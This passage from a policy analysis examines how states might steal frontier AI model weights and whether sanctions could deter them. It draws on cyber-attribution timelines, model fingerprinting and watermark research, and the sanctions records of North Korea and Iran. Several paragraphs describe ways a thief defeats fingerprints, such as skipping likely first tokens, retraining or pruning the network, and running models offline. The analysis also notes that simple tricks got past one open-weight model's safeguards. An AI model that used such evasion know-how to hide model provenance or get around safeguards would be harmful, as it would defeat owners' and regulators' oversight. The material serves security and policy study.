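| WannaCry | May 12, 2017 | North Korea, December 19, 2017 | 7 months | Britain: "highly likely" |
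| NotPetya | June 27, 2017 | Russia, February 15, 2018 | 8 months | Britain: "almost certainly" |
| Equifax | September 7, 2017 | Four Chinese army officers, February 10, 2020 | 29 months | Criminal charges, but no trial |
| SolarWinds | December 13, 2020 | Russia, April 15, 2021 | 4 months | United States: "high confidence" |
| Microsoft Exchange | March 2, 2021 | China, July 19, 2021 | 4½ months | United States: "high degree of confidence" |

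Theft of model weights would probably most resemble the Equifax case, which took the longest. The hackers quietly copied the records of about 147 million people from the American credit bureau and did nothing visible with them. Sony's attackers, by contrast, wiped its computers, published its emails and threatened cinemas.

These figures also leave out the time before anyone noticed. The SolarWinds hackers, who spied on their victims through a tampered software update, had entered the company's network by September 2019. That was 15 months before the hack became public and 19 months before the United States formally blamed Russia. *The Offline Turn*, by the pseudonymous security analyst cyberwarrior76 (2026), puts the usual lag between North Korean hacking and official American disclosures about it at one to three years.

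Proving that a government was behind a theft can be harder than proving the theft, as the dismissed espionage counts against Linwei Ding suggest.

The strongest official accusation so far about copied AI models is vague about the Chinese government's role. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Because the accusation concerns distillation rather than stolen weights, the victims had records to examine. Even so, the agencies took nearly two years to publish and said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered the extraction.

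The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either model was released. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have merged several rounds of distillation into one. That would not undermine the general accusation, but an accused government could use such errors to cast doubt on the rest of the advisory.

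In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot credited original improvements to the model's architecture, DW (2026) reported. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and argued that Chinese and American companies commonly use distillation, according to a summary of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

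### Recognising a copied model

When a copied model appears in public, its owner has a good chance of recognising it. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on a website for sharing AI models. Within days the French company Mistral confirmed that this was an internal model it had shared privately with customers.

The most reliable tests compare weights directly. Two models trained separately from random starting points end up with very different weights, even if they behave alike, while a modified copy keeps much of the original's structure. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a test that multiplies matrices of weights from each layer, removes a pattern that all such networks develop in training, and compares what is left. The score is near one for related models and near zero for unrelated ones.

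In experiments on small models, this test separated every altered copy from every independent or distilled model, including copies whose weights the researchers had rearranged to hide their origin. It also correctly classified ten public models the size of real products, three related to Meta's LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated. However, it works only on models with the same number and width of layers, and it can show that two models share an ancestor but not which came first.

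*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that long retraining, or cutting out parts of the network, can change the weights enough to weaken such tests, so a thief could try either to obscure the evidence. A result that suggests copying can also be disputed. In 2025 *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, and concluded that Huawei had apparently built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei's AI laboratory denied it. Outsiders could at least examine the evidence, because both companies had published their weights.

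If investigators can only send questions to the suspect model, the owner needs to have planted a marker in the original before the theft. For example, the owner can train the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it is almost certainly a copy.

Whoever runs the copy can interfere with its answers. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on ten schemes for recognising models, most of which used planted or specially chosen questions. The attacks hid the sign of ownership every time for eight schemes, and 94% and 65% of the time for the other two, while keeping the models useful. A memorised answer is usually the model's most likely reply, so in one attack the thief's software skips the most likely first words of every reply. This suppresses the planted answer even if the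 thief doesn't know the secret question.

Tests that look for natural quirks can also perform worse outside the laboratory. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether the number of tokens a service counts in a text reveals which model it is running. The method made no mistakes during development. On new data, it could assess only half the pairs of models, partly because some services blocked requests or left out the counts. Among the pairs it could assess, it recognised only half of those that were related.

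A model picks each word partly at random, and a company can watermark the text by replacing that randomness with numbers generated from a secret key. The text reads normally but contains a pattern that the company can detect, and a model trained on enough of it picks up a faint version of the pattern. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, looked for this trace in 1,200 small models that they had distilled from a watermarked one. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their method detected 79% of the models for the easiest type of watermark and 45% for the hardest. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

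Those are useful rates for public models. If investigators tested 1,000 models, of which 20 were distilled, they would catch about nine even with the hardest watermark, and would wrongly accuse about one. But the method would probably miss a stolen copy, because the company keeps the key and the software that applies it. A thief who runs the weights with ordinary software gets text with no watermark.

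This makes it hard to know what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent meant on July 21, 2026, when he said officials had found "watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese ones. MeriTalk quoted him raising the possibility of sanctions, but he named no models and gave no technical evidence. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text only from Claude models released since August 2026, so he cannot have meant that watermark. He may have meant Google's, which has been in use since 2024.

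Bessent may also have used the word loosely for some other trace of distillation. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found one such trace in OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which use unusual characters more often than other models do. Models distilled from them can do the same. The paper also presents a more general test, which measures how much more likely a model is than an earlier version of itself to produce a suspected teacher's answers. This test identified the right teacher among four candidates almost every time. A simpler test that did not use the earlier version was right 29% of the time for one teacher and never for the other two. But each model tested had only one teacher, and developers may combine several in practice.

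### A model that runs in secret

All of these tests require the suspect model's weights or its answers, and Tarvia's army would provide neither. It could run the model on machines with no internet connection, so no AI company would have a record of its questions.

North Korean hackers have already started running models this way, though no one has shown that these models were stolen. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, a hacking group linked to North Korean military intelligence, had installed three programs for running language models on a server it used for attacks. It had also set up a tool for searching documents with AI. According to cyberwarrior76, one recovered query was a request for an AI system to search a set of documents for passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys.

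The programs are free, and people ordinarily use them to run open-weight models. Genians found no sign that the group was training models, and its evidence does not suggest that the group had stolen any. The finding rests on one company's investigation. Still, it shows how a mistake might expose the use of a stolen model. Kimsuky ran its models on a server that it also used for hacking, and Genians was already watching that server. An army that kept a stolen model on a separate machine would leave investigators much less evidence.

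Intelligence agencies could instead look for effects, such as Tarvia's hackers suddenly writing attacks far beyond their usual skill. This would be grounds for suspicion but not proof of theft, because the hackers could have legally downloaded a capable model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic researchers, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself. So could Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations about five months earlier. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the report's simulated tests.

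Proof is most likely to come from defectors, intercepted messages and spies, and a government may be unable to share this intelligence with its allies.

### Why nobody can confirm deletion

When a state gives up centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, inspectors can count them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors watched Iran move thousands into sealed storage before the main sanctions were lifted. Centrifuges are hard to make and need large halls and a lot of power, and the uranium they process leaves detectable traces. Inspectors can also compare how much uranium went into a plant with how much came out.

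None of this works for model weights. Copying the file uses up no special material, and an encrypted copy looks like random data. Inspectors do not know how many copies existed, so they cannot tell whether all of them have been destroyed.

They could verify that a particular machine no longer holds the file. If they know how much storage it has, they can fill all of it with random data and then ask for the data back. The machine can return the data only if it has overwritten everything else. But this test would not detect a copy on a drive that Tarvia did not bring to them, or one that it has already given to an ally.

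Tarvia could also keep most of the benefit of the weights by distilling them into a new model before deleting them. Thakur and Khoury's test would correctly classify the new model as not a copy.

The coalition would learn little from a search that found no hidden drive. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that Tarvia is hiding something. If inspectors would find hidden centrifuges 90% of the time, a search that finds nothing reduces that chance to about 9%. If they would find a hidden drive only 10% of the time, the same result reduces it to about 47%.

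This weakens any promise to lift sanctions in return for deletion. A coalition that insists on certainty will never lift them, and if Tarvia expects that, it has no reason to delete anything. Iraq had a similar problem with weapons that were much easier to verify. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons, and for years it could not convince inspectors that the weapons were gone.

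A coalition could instead tie sanctions relief to Tarvia's chips. Like centrifuges, chips can be checked, because companies make them in known numbers and large clusters use a lot of power. Members could suspend some sanctions while Tarvia kept its chips in a monitored building, and restore those sanctions if it stopped cooperating. Tarvia could still run a few copies of the model in secret, as it could under a chip embargo.

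### How quickly a stolen model loses value

Deleting a stolen model matters less if open-weight models soon match it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available closed model, had reached the same score on a combined measure of ability 93 days before that date. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. Using a different index, Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

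Sanctions take longer. The United States imposed them 39 days after the Sony hack became public, four months after SolarWinds and eight and a half months after NotPetya. They then take time to work, because a government can live on its reserves for a while and keep using the chips it had before an embargo. If a state stole a closed model on its release day, free models could catch up with it before anyone accused the state of the theft.

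Suppose a stolen model is at first worth $10 million a day more to the thief than the best open-weight model, and that this advantage falls linearly to zero over T days. The total gain is $10 million × T ÷ 2. If sanctions arrive after t days, the share of the gain still to come is (1 − t/T)². The table uses t = 150, which would be fairly quick.

| Time until a free model catches up | Total gain from theft | Share still to come on day 150 |
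|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $450 million | None |
| 200 days | $1 billion | 6% |
| 10 years | $18 billion | 92% |

Theft is easier to deter when free models catch up with the stolen one quickly. If the chance of punishment is 25%, the threatened loss has to exceed $1.8 billion when they catch up in 90 days and $4 billion when they take 200 days. But a quick catch-up also makes sanctions imposed after the theft nearly useless for limiting what the thief does with the model. And some gains come early and last. A hacker who uses the model to enter a power company's network in the first week may still be there two years later.

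General scores may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

The gap is also wider for hacking, the use Tarvia's army has in mind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking. Raschka put Kimi K3 at 95 days behind in general ability when it came out, but Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that it did significantly worse than other frontier models in a joint British and American government test of cyber skills.

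Raschka's comparison also counts only from a closed model's public release, though developers may have had equally good private models for months before that. Unreleased models are therefore the most valuable to steal. A spy who steals a model three months before its release gets those three months as well, which could roughly double the 90 days in the first row of the table.

Policy could lengthen the gap too. If the American agencies are right that Chinese companies depend on distillation, a successful crackdown on it would make their open-weight models worse, so stolen weights would stay valuable for longer. An agreement that halted training would have a much larger effect. It would give sanctions years to work, as in the last row of the table, but would also make the theft worth forty times as much as in the first row.

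## What sanctions did to North Korea's cyber theft

North Korea is the closest real counterpart to Tarvia. It is poor, has few legal exports, employs skilled hackers and has been under UN sanctions since 2006. Nobody has shown that it has stolen a frontier model, but it has stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, which can be sent without a bank. Its record is the best available test of whether penalties stop digital theft by a state already cut off from most of the world economy.

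### UN sanctions and recorded trade

The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea days after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006. For ten years its resolutions dealt mainly with weapons. They banned trade in arms and missile parts, froze the assets of named officials and companies, and banned sales of luxury goods to the country. After two more nuclear tests in 2016, the Council turned to the wider economy. It capped exports of coal, the country's most valuable product, and in 2017 it banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles. In December 2017 it limited imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year and gave governments two years to send North Korean workers home. China and Russia voted for all these resolutions.

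South Korea's trade-promotion agency, KOTRA, estimates that North Korea's exports fell by more than 90%, from $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018. Total trade fell less steeply, from $6.5 billion to $2.8 billion, because the country kept importing. These figures come mostly from the customs records of its trading partners, above all China, so they leave out smuggled coal and oil. Few governments have lost so much of their legal export income so quickly, but North Korea still kept its nuclear weapons.

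### Sanctions on the hackers and their helpers

The measures against hacking came mostly from the United States, where the Treasury sanctioned the targets below.

| Date | Main targets |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | The Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's military intelligence agency, after the Sony hack |
| September 2018 | Park Jin Hyok, a programmer charged over the Sony hack, and his employer |
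| September 2019 | The Lazarus Group and two of its branches |
| March 2020 | Two Chinese men accused of laundering stolen cryptocurrency |
| May and August 2022 | Blender and Tornado Cash, services that hide the origin of cryptocurrency |
| April 2023 | Two traders, Wu Huihui and Cheng Hung Man, and a North Korean banker |
| May 2023 | Chinyong, a company that sends IT workers abroad |
| November 2023 | Sinbad, another service for hiding the origin of funds, and the Kimsuky hackers |
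| January 2025 | A defence ministry department that runs IT workers, and its front companies |

"Lazarus Group" is a loose name for several hacking teams within the Reconnaissance General Bureau. The FBI blames one of them, TraderTraitor, for the two largest cryptocurrency thefts on record, both of which came years after the 2019 sanctions.

The listings probably did the hackers very little harm. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by eleven governments, found that nearly all the hacking units and IT workers it identified answered to bodies already under UN sanctions. (DPRK is short for North Korea's official name.) In the condition for deterrence, (p − q) × L > G, the chance of sanctions without theft, q, was already close to one. Since theft added almost nothing to that risk, harsher penalties did almost nothing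 more to deter it.

Sanctions on the services that launder the money had a better chance of working, because those services have other customers to lose. They include mixers such as Blender, Sinbad and Tornado Cash, which pool many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. Money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by about two-thirds in the month after the Treasury sanctioned it. North Korean hackers moved some of their laundering to Sinbad, which the tracing company Elliptic thought was probably Blender under a new name.

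US law also limited the sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of programs on a public network whose core nobody can alter or switch off. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that such programs are not anyone's property, so the Treasury could not block them under IEEPA. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on March 21, 2025. The monitoring team found that North Korea's hackers used Tornado Cash in 2024, while the sanctions were still in force, and in 2025. *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, reports that the wallet behind part of the Binance theft in October 2026 also got its funds through Tornado Cash.

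The IT workers take remote jobs with foreign companies under false names and send most of their wages to the government, and some also steal from their employers. Although the UN banned such work in 2017, the monitoring team found these workers in at least eight countries, including 1,000 to 1,500 in China. Chinyong's teams used to work from Dubai and now work from Russia, Laos and China. Sanctions can close a front company, but its workers can start again with only laptops and new names.

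### Counting the thefts

Blockchains publicly record every cryptocurrency transfer, so when thieves empty a company's accounts, anyone can see how much they took and work out its value that day. Identifying the thieves is harder, and investigators look for links with earlier thefts. 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that the thieves in the Binance case mixed the money with funds from a theft at another exchange, Bitget, which investigators had already blamed on North Korea. Chainalysis attributed the Binance theft to TraderTraitor about eight hours after the money began to move, and the FBI blamed North Korea within two days.

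The totals differ because investigators use different standards for attributing thefts to North Korea. The UN's experts counted suspected North Korean thefts, using reports from governments and companies and their own enquiries. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counts only thefts that its members can attribute with a high degree of certainty. For 2024 it lists 31 thefts worth $1.19 billion. Chainalysis counted 47 worth $1.34 billion, according to ThaiCERT's *North Korean hackers stole over $1.34 billion worth of cryptocurrency in 2024* (2024). The two counts are not independent, because Chainalysis helped the team's member governments with theirs.

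The companies also revise their figures. Chainalysis explains in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) that its totals for illicit funds are lower bounds, since they cover only the criminal accounts it has identified so far. But it cut its estimate of North Korea's thefts in 2023 from $1 billion to $660 million after deciding that other thieves had probably carried out some of the large ones.

Asia Times reports Chainalysis's figure of at least $2.02 billion for 2025. The US State Department's total was also just over $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The 2026 figure comes from *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* by TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis. The last column of the table shows the tracing company's total for each year minus that year's largest theft.

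| Year | Governments or UN experts | Tracing companies | Largest theft the FBI blamed on North Korea | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.63 billion to over $1 billion | $1.7 billion | Ronin, $0.62 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2023 | Over $0.75 billion | $0.66 billion | Atomic Wallet, $0.1 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 2024 | $1.19 billion | $1.34 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $0.31 billion | $1.0 billion |
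| 2025 | Over $2 billion | $2.02 billion | Bybit, $1.46 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 2026, to October 30 | No total yet | $7.4 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion | $1.0 billion |

Chainalysis's latest total for North Korean theft is $13.24 billion, covering 2021 to October 29, 2026, the day of the Binance theft. 品傳媒 noted that reports of the figure did not say whether it included Binance. It must, because Chainalysis's total for all years through 2025 was only $6.75 billion, and no other theft in 2026 was nearly large enough to explain the difference.

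### Whether sanctions slowed the thefts or drove them

North Korea's crypto thefts grew greatly under sanctions. *How North Korea Pulled Off $2 Billion in Crypto Theft in 2025* (Bashir, 2025) reports that Chainalysis's total for 2025 was about 570% higher than for 2020, which implies about $300 million in 2020. But the growth since 2022 comes from a few huge thefts. Without the largest theft each year, the total has moved between about $0.6 billion and $1.1 billion with no clear trend. Leaving out the largest thefts understates the threat, though, because the hackers prefer a few big targets. Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion in thefts since 2017 that TRM Labs counts.

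Rising prices explain part of the increase. One bitcoin cost about $7,000 at the start of 2020 and around $100,000 for much of 2025, so the same number of stolen coins would be worth far more. Price changes have much less effect on North Korea's share of all cryptocurrency stolen. Chainalysis put this share at 15% in 2021, 61% in 2024 and about 59% in 2025. TRM Labs put it at 66% for the first half of 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). North Korea did become a much bigger thief relative to other thieves, but most of that change had happened by 2024.

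None of the American sanctions listings was followed by a lasting fall in thefts. Thefts did fall in 2023, the year after the Treasury sanctioned Blender and Tornado Cash, but the 2022 crash in cryptocurrency prices could also explain that fall, and thefts doubled in 2024.

It is unclear whether sanctions made the thefts worse. The monitoring team says North Korea turned to cryptocurrency around 2017, when sanctions were tightening, its economy was worsening, and the new industry had weak security and little regulation. This fits the sceptics' argument that a government which loses legal income will steal more. But North Korean hackers had already taken $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016, before the Council restricted coal. They might well have moved on to cryptocurrency anyway, because robbing an exchange takes little money and the rewards were growing.

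No one can observe how much North Korea would have stolen without sanctions. It might have stolen less because it needed the money less, or more because its hackers could have bought equipment and opened bank accounts more easily. But the record is strong evidence against the idea that more penalties will stop an already isolated state from stealing.

North Korea's case also shows how far theft can replace lost trade. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, cryptocurrency thefts made up about a third of the country's foreign-currency income in 2024, which implies a total income of roughly $3.6 billion. The team thinks the country probably earned more that year than it had before the trade bans of 2016 and 2017. This estimate values the cryptocurrency at the time it was stolen, so the government's real income was lower.

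### What freezes and launderers take

In February 2025, TraderTraitor stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said investigators had frozen only about 4% of it. The monitoring team reported that the thieves had converted all the money into ordinary currency by September, presumably meaning all that they still controlled.

The response to the Binance theft was much faster. The money began to leave at about 4:20 p.m. New York time on October 29, 2026, and the first freezes had begun by 5:14. TRM Labs counted nearly $2.7 billion frozen by the next day, or 42% of the total. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) gives a slightly later figure of about $3 billion.

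The kind of cryptocurrency mattered as well as the speed. The Bybit thieves took mostly ether, which no company controls. The Binance thieves took billions in stablecoins, whose issuers promise to redeem them for dollars and can freeze them at any address. The thieves hurried to exchange the stablecoins before they could be frozen. Chainalysis watched them turn $325 million of stablecoins into $285 million of ether in about 20 minutes, a loss of 12%.

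North Korea may not bear the cost of later freezes. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks its hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the loss if the money is frozen, so they should offer less for the next haul. If they want to keep 10% of what they handle and expect to lose 4% to freezes, as at Bybit, they can pay 86 cents for each stolen dollar. If they expect to lose 45%, they can pay only 45 cents. A second theft the size of Binance would still bring Pyongyang about $2.9 billion, more than enough to make it worth trying.

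Obstacles to moving money have defeated a theft at least once. In March 2024, people who were probably North Korean IT workers stole $62.5 million from Munchables, an online game. The services that could move the money quickly accepted only small amounts at a time, and the official route had a two-week wait. The thieves cashed out $6,220 and returned the rest the next day. This was a case of denial, since they gave the money back because they could not use it, not because they feared punishment.

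Most of the people who turn cryptocurrency into cash for North Korea are in China. The monitoring team traced laundered money to at least fifteen Chinese banks. Since 2023 its members have repeatedly given China the names, bank details and in some cases photographs of traders, including Wu and Cheng, and China has not indicated that it took any action. The wider laundering business is growing. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion for criminals of all kinds in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). American sanctions put much less pressure on traders who don't need dollars than on banks that do.

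### Russia's veto and what Russia buys

From 2009 a panel of experts investigated violations of the UN sanctions, and the Security Council renewed its mandate every year. On March 28, 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, after failing to get an expiry date added to the sanctions. Thirteen members voted to keep the panel and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. It had been investigating reports that North Korea was sending Russia weapons for the war in Ukraine, which the UN arms embargo forbids. Several governments accused Russia of trying to hide this trade.

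The veto left the sanctions in force, because removing them needs a new vote that the United States, Britain or France could block. In October 2024, eleven governments founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work. They are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Chinese and Russian experts sat on the old panel and could hold up its findings. The new team can name Chinese banks without China's approval, but its members are all either the United States or its allies and close partners, and its reports do not have the UN's authority. It has tried to make up for this by showing its findings to the countries concerned, and it notified 35 of them before publishing *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026).

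Russia has given North Korea much of what the sanctions were meant to withhold. It has bought billions of dollars' worth of weapons. In its first report, in May 2025, the monitoring team said that Russia had delivered air-defence equipment and, between March and October 2024, more than a million barrels of refined oil, over twice the UN's annual limit. At the end of 2025, six years after the deadline for sending them home, between 15,000 and 30,000 North Koreans were working in Russia, some of them building military drones. They earned an average of $7,500 a year each, or between $110 million and $225 million in total, and their government takes 80% to 90% of such wages.

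Western governments have answered with more sanctions. In October 2026 the European Union listed North Koreans and Russian organisations for helping the weapons programmes (Reddy, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*, 2026). North Korea had said in September that no new sanctions would block its development (Reuters, *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*, 2026). Two days after the Binance theft, its foreign ministry called a joint statement in support of sanctions a "strategic failure" (Yonhap, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). It would say this whether or not the sanctions hurt, but the claim is easier to believe now that a permanent member of the Security Council is a major customer.

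Russia backed the toughest sanctions on North Korea in 2017 but was undermining them within seven years, once it needed North Korean artillery shells. A member of an AI coalition could likewise undermine sanctions on Tarvia if it came to need something from that country.

### Why weights are harder to freeze than money

North Korea's army can't use stolen cryptocurrency until somebody accepts it in exchange for cash or goods. The thieves have to deal with exchanges, brokers and banks, and governments can intervene at each of these. But an army that has the chips can run a stolen model on its own machines without anyone else's help.

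Binance could see that its coins were gone and where they went. A company whose model weights are copied still has the original, so it may not notice the theft, and there is no public record of where the copy went. Freezes saved over 40% of the Binance money, but no issuer can freeze a copied file.

North Korea's thefts from defence companies are a closer comparison to the theft of AI models. Its hackers steal designs that help it build missiles and other weapons, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that they were still doing so in 2025. Engineers can use these designs without laundering them, so sanctions can only make it harder to get the parts and materials, much as a chip embargo makes it harder to run a model on a large scale.

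Financial sanctions would still matter if a thief wanted to make money from the weights. A government that sold copies would need buyers and a way to be paid. North Korean hackers have tried this kind of trade: in 2024 they offered a Russian-speaking criminal group data stolen from NASA and others. If they used a stolen model to rob exchanges, they would have to launder the proceeds as they do now. A government that used the model for spying or weapons research would not need to find buyers, collect payment or launder money.

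The stolen money can also buy the hardware. Tarvia's 3,136 chips would cost about $183 million at smugglers' prices. Some $3.7 billion from the Binance theft escaped the first freezes, enough to buy that many chips twenty times over, or ten times if half were lost to laundering.

North Korea's hackers already want the kind of help a stolen frontier model would give them. Two of the teams that steal cryptocurrency have obtained ChatGPT accounts, and one of them also uses DeepSeek. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that North Korean users, some of them linked to one of those teams, had used its tools to fix code and look up hacking software.

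## What sanctions did to Iran's nuclear programme and hacking

Iran is a fairer test of economic pressure than North Korea, which had little legal trade left to lose by the time its hackers turned to cryptocurrency. Iran normally exports a lot of oil, a trade that other governments can cut off, and its leaders have prized their nuclear programme for decades. Iranian hackers have also stolen research from hundreds of universities, which resembles the theft of model weights more closely than robbing a cryptocurrency exchange does.

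Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to raise that share, a process called enrichment. Most nuclear power stations need 3% to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. The early stages take the most work, so uranium at 60% has already had nearly all the enrichment work a bomb requires.

### Oil exports and enriched uranium

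The oil figures below are rounded estimates. Except for 2017, the uranium figures come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear sites. The 2017 figure is the limit Iran had accepted, and the 2013 figure counts only uranium held as gas.

| Date | Crude oil exports, barrels a day | Enriched uranium | Highest enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2009 | 2.4 million | 1,200 kg | Under 5% |
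| Late 2013 | 1.2 million | 5,000 kg | 20% |
| 2017 | 2.1 million | No more than 203 kg | 3.67% |
| Late 2020 | 0.4 million | 2,443 kg | 4.5% |
| June 2025 | 1.6 million | 9,875 kg | 60% |

Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium shrank only under the 2015 nuclear deal, when most of the oil trade had come back. In both periods of heavy sanctions, Iran lost at least half its exports and enriched more uranium.

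Before 2010 the pressure on Iran was fairly light. The United States had banned nearly all trade with Iran in 1995, but other countries kept buying its oil. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany, then resumed it in 2006. The UN Security Council demanded that July that Iran stop enriching, and in December it imposed its first sanctions, aimed mainly at nuclear and missile supplies. Iran went from 164 working centrifuges in the spring of 2006 to about 8,700 installed by November 2009.

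Outside pressure may have had one important success in those years. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that in 2003 Iran had stopped a separate, secret effort to design a nuclear weapon, mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure. The UN had not yet imposed any sanctions on Iran then, but Iran's leaders had just seen Natanz exposed and the United States invade neighbouring Iraq.

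Severe economic pressure began in 2010. Under American laws, foreign banks that dealt with Iran risked penalties, and in 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's economic output fell by about 7% that year and the rial lost more than half its value. Over the same period Iran more than doubled its centrifuges, to about 19,000, and began enriching uranium to 20%.

The programme might have grown faster without sanctions. Most of its centrifuges were of an old, unreliable design, partly because Iran had trouble buying the special steel and carbon fibre that better ones need. But sabotage also slowed the programme, so it is hard to say how much of the delay sanctions caused. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009 and 2010.

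### Pain, resolve and the 2015 deal

Iran accepted a temporary freeze in November 2013 and a full agreement in July 2015. It cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, and shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia. American officials estimated that the deal extended the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States, the European Union and the UN lifted their main nuclear sanctions in January 2016.

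Richard Nephew, the lead sanctions expert on the American negotiating team from August 2013 to December 2014, later explained the deal in terms of pain and resolve. In *The Art of Sanctions* (2017), pain is the harm that sanctions do, and resolve is the target's determination to carry on despite it. Both change over time, because governments adapt. When the United States tried to cut off Iran's petrol imports in 2010, Iran refined more petrol, used less of it, and sold more of other goods, such as cement. Pain can also spread to goods that no sanction covers, and ordinary Iranians felt the pressure when the price of chicken jumped.

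Nephew thinks sanctions have the most effect when they cause as much pain as the governments imposing them can sustain and further measures would add little. He thinks those governments should negotiate then, before the target adapts. He does not credit the deal to economic coercion alone, because sanctions made a negotiation possible but the negotiators still had to find terms that Iran would accept.

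A simple condition shows why the terms matter so much. Let V be what sanctions relief is worth to the target, c the chance it gives that the relief will last, and D the value it places on what it must give up. It accepts a deal if

c × V > D.

Suppose Iran values sanctions relief at $200 billion and thinks the relief is 80% likely to last, for an expected value of $160 billion. If Iran values its whole enrichment programme at $250 billion, it will refuse to give the programme up. But under the same sanctions, it will accept a deal that lets it keep a small, inspected programme if it loses only $100 billion of that value.

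Critics of the sanctions think the deal became possible more because the United States reduced its demands than because of economic pressure on Iran. Trita Parsi argues in *Losing an Enemy* (2017) that the decisive change was the United States accepting that Iran would go on enriching uranium. The Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran stop all enrichment, and Iran never did. In 2005, before any UN sanctions, Iran had offered the Europeans a plan that would start with about 3,000 centrifuges and allow for many more later. The deal reached after ten years of pressure let Iran run 5,060.

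The critics are right that the concession was necessary, since even the sanctions of 2012 did not persuade Iran to stop enriching. But an earlier offer suggests that the concession alone was not enough. In October 2009 the United States and other powers proposed that Iran send most of its enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel, without having to end enrichment. Iran's negotiators agreed in principle, but its politicians then rejected the plan. This is weak evidence, because Iran was in political turmoil after a disputed election, but it fits Nephew's view that Iran needed a strong economic reason to settle.

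### Withdrawal and the return of UN sanctions

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. His administration restored sanctions under a policy of "maximum pressure" and again demanded that Iran end all enrichment. Iran's oil exports fell by about four-fifths between 2017 and 2020.

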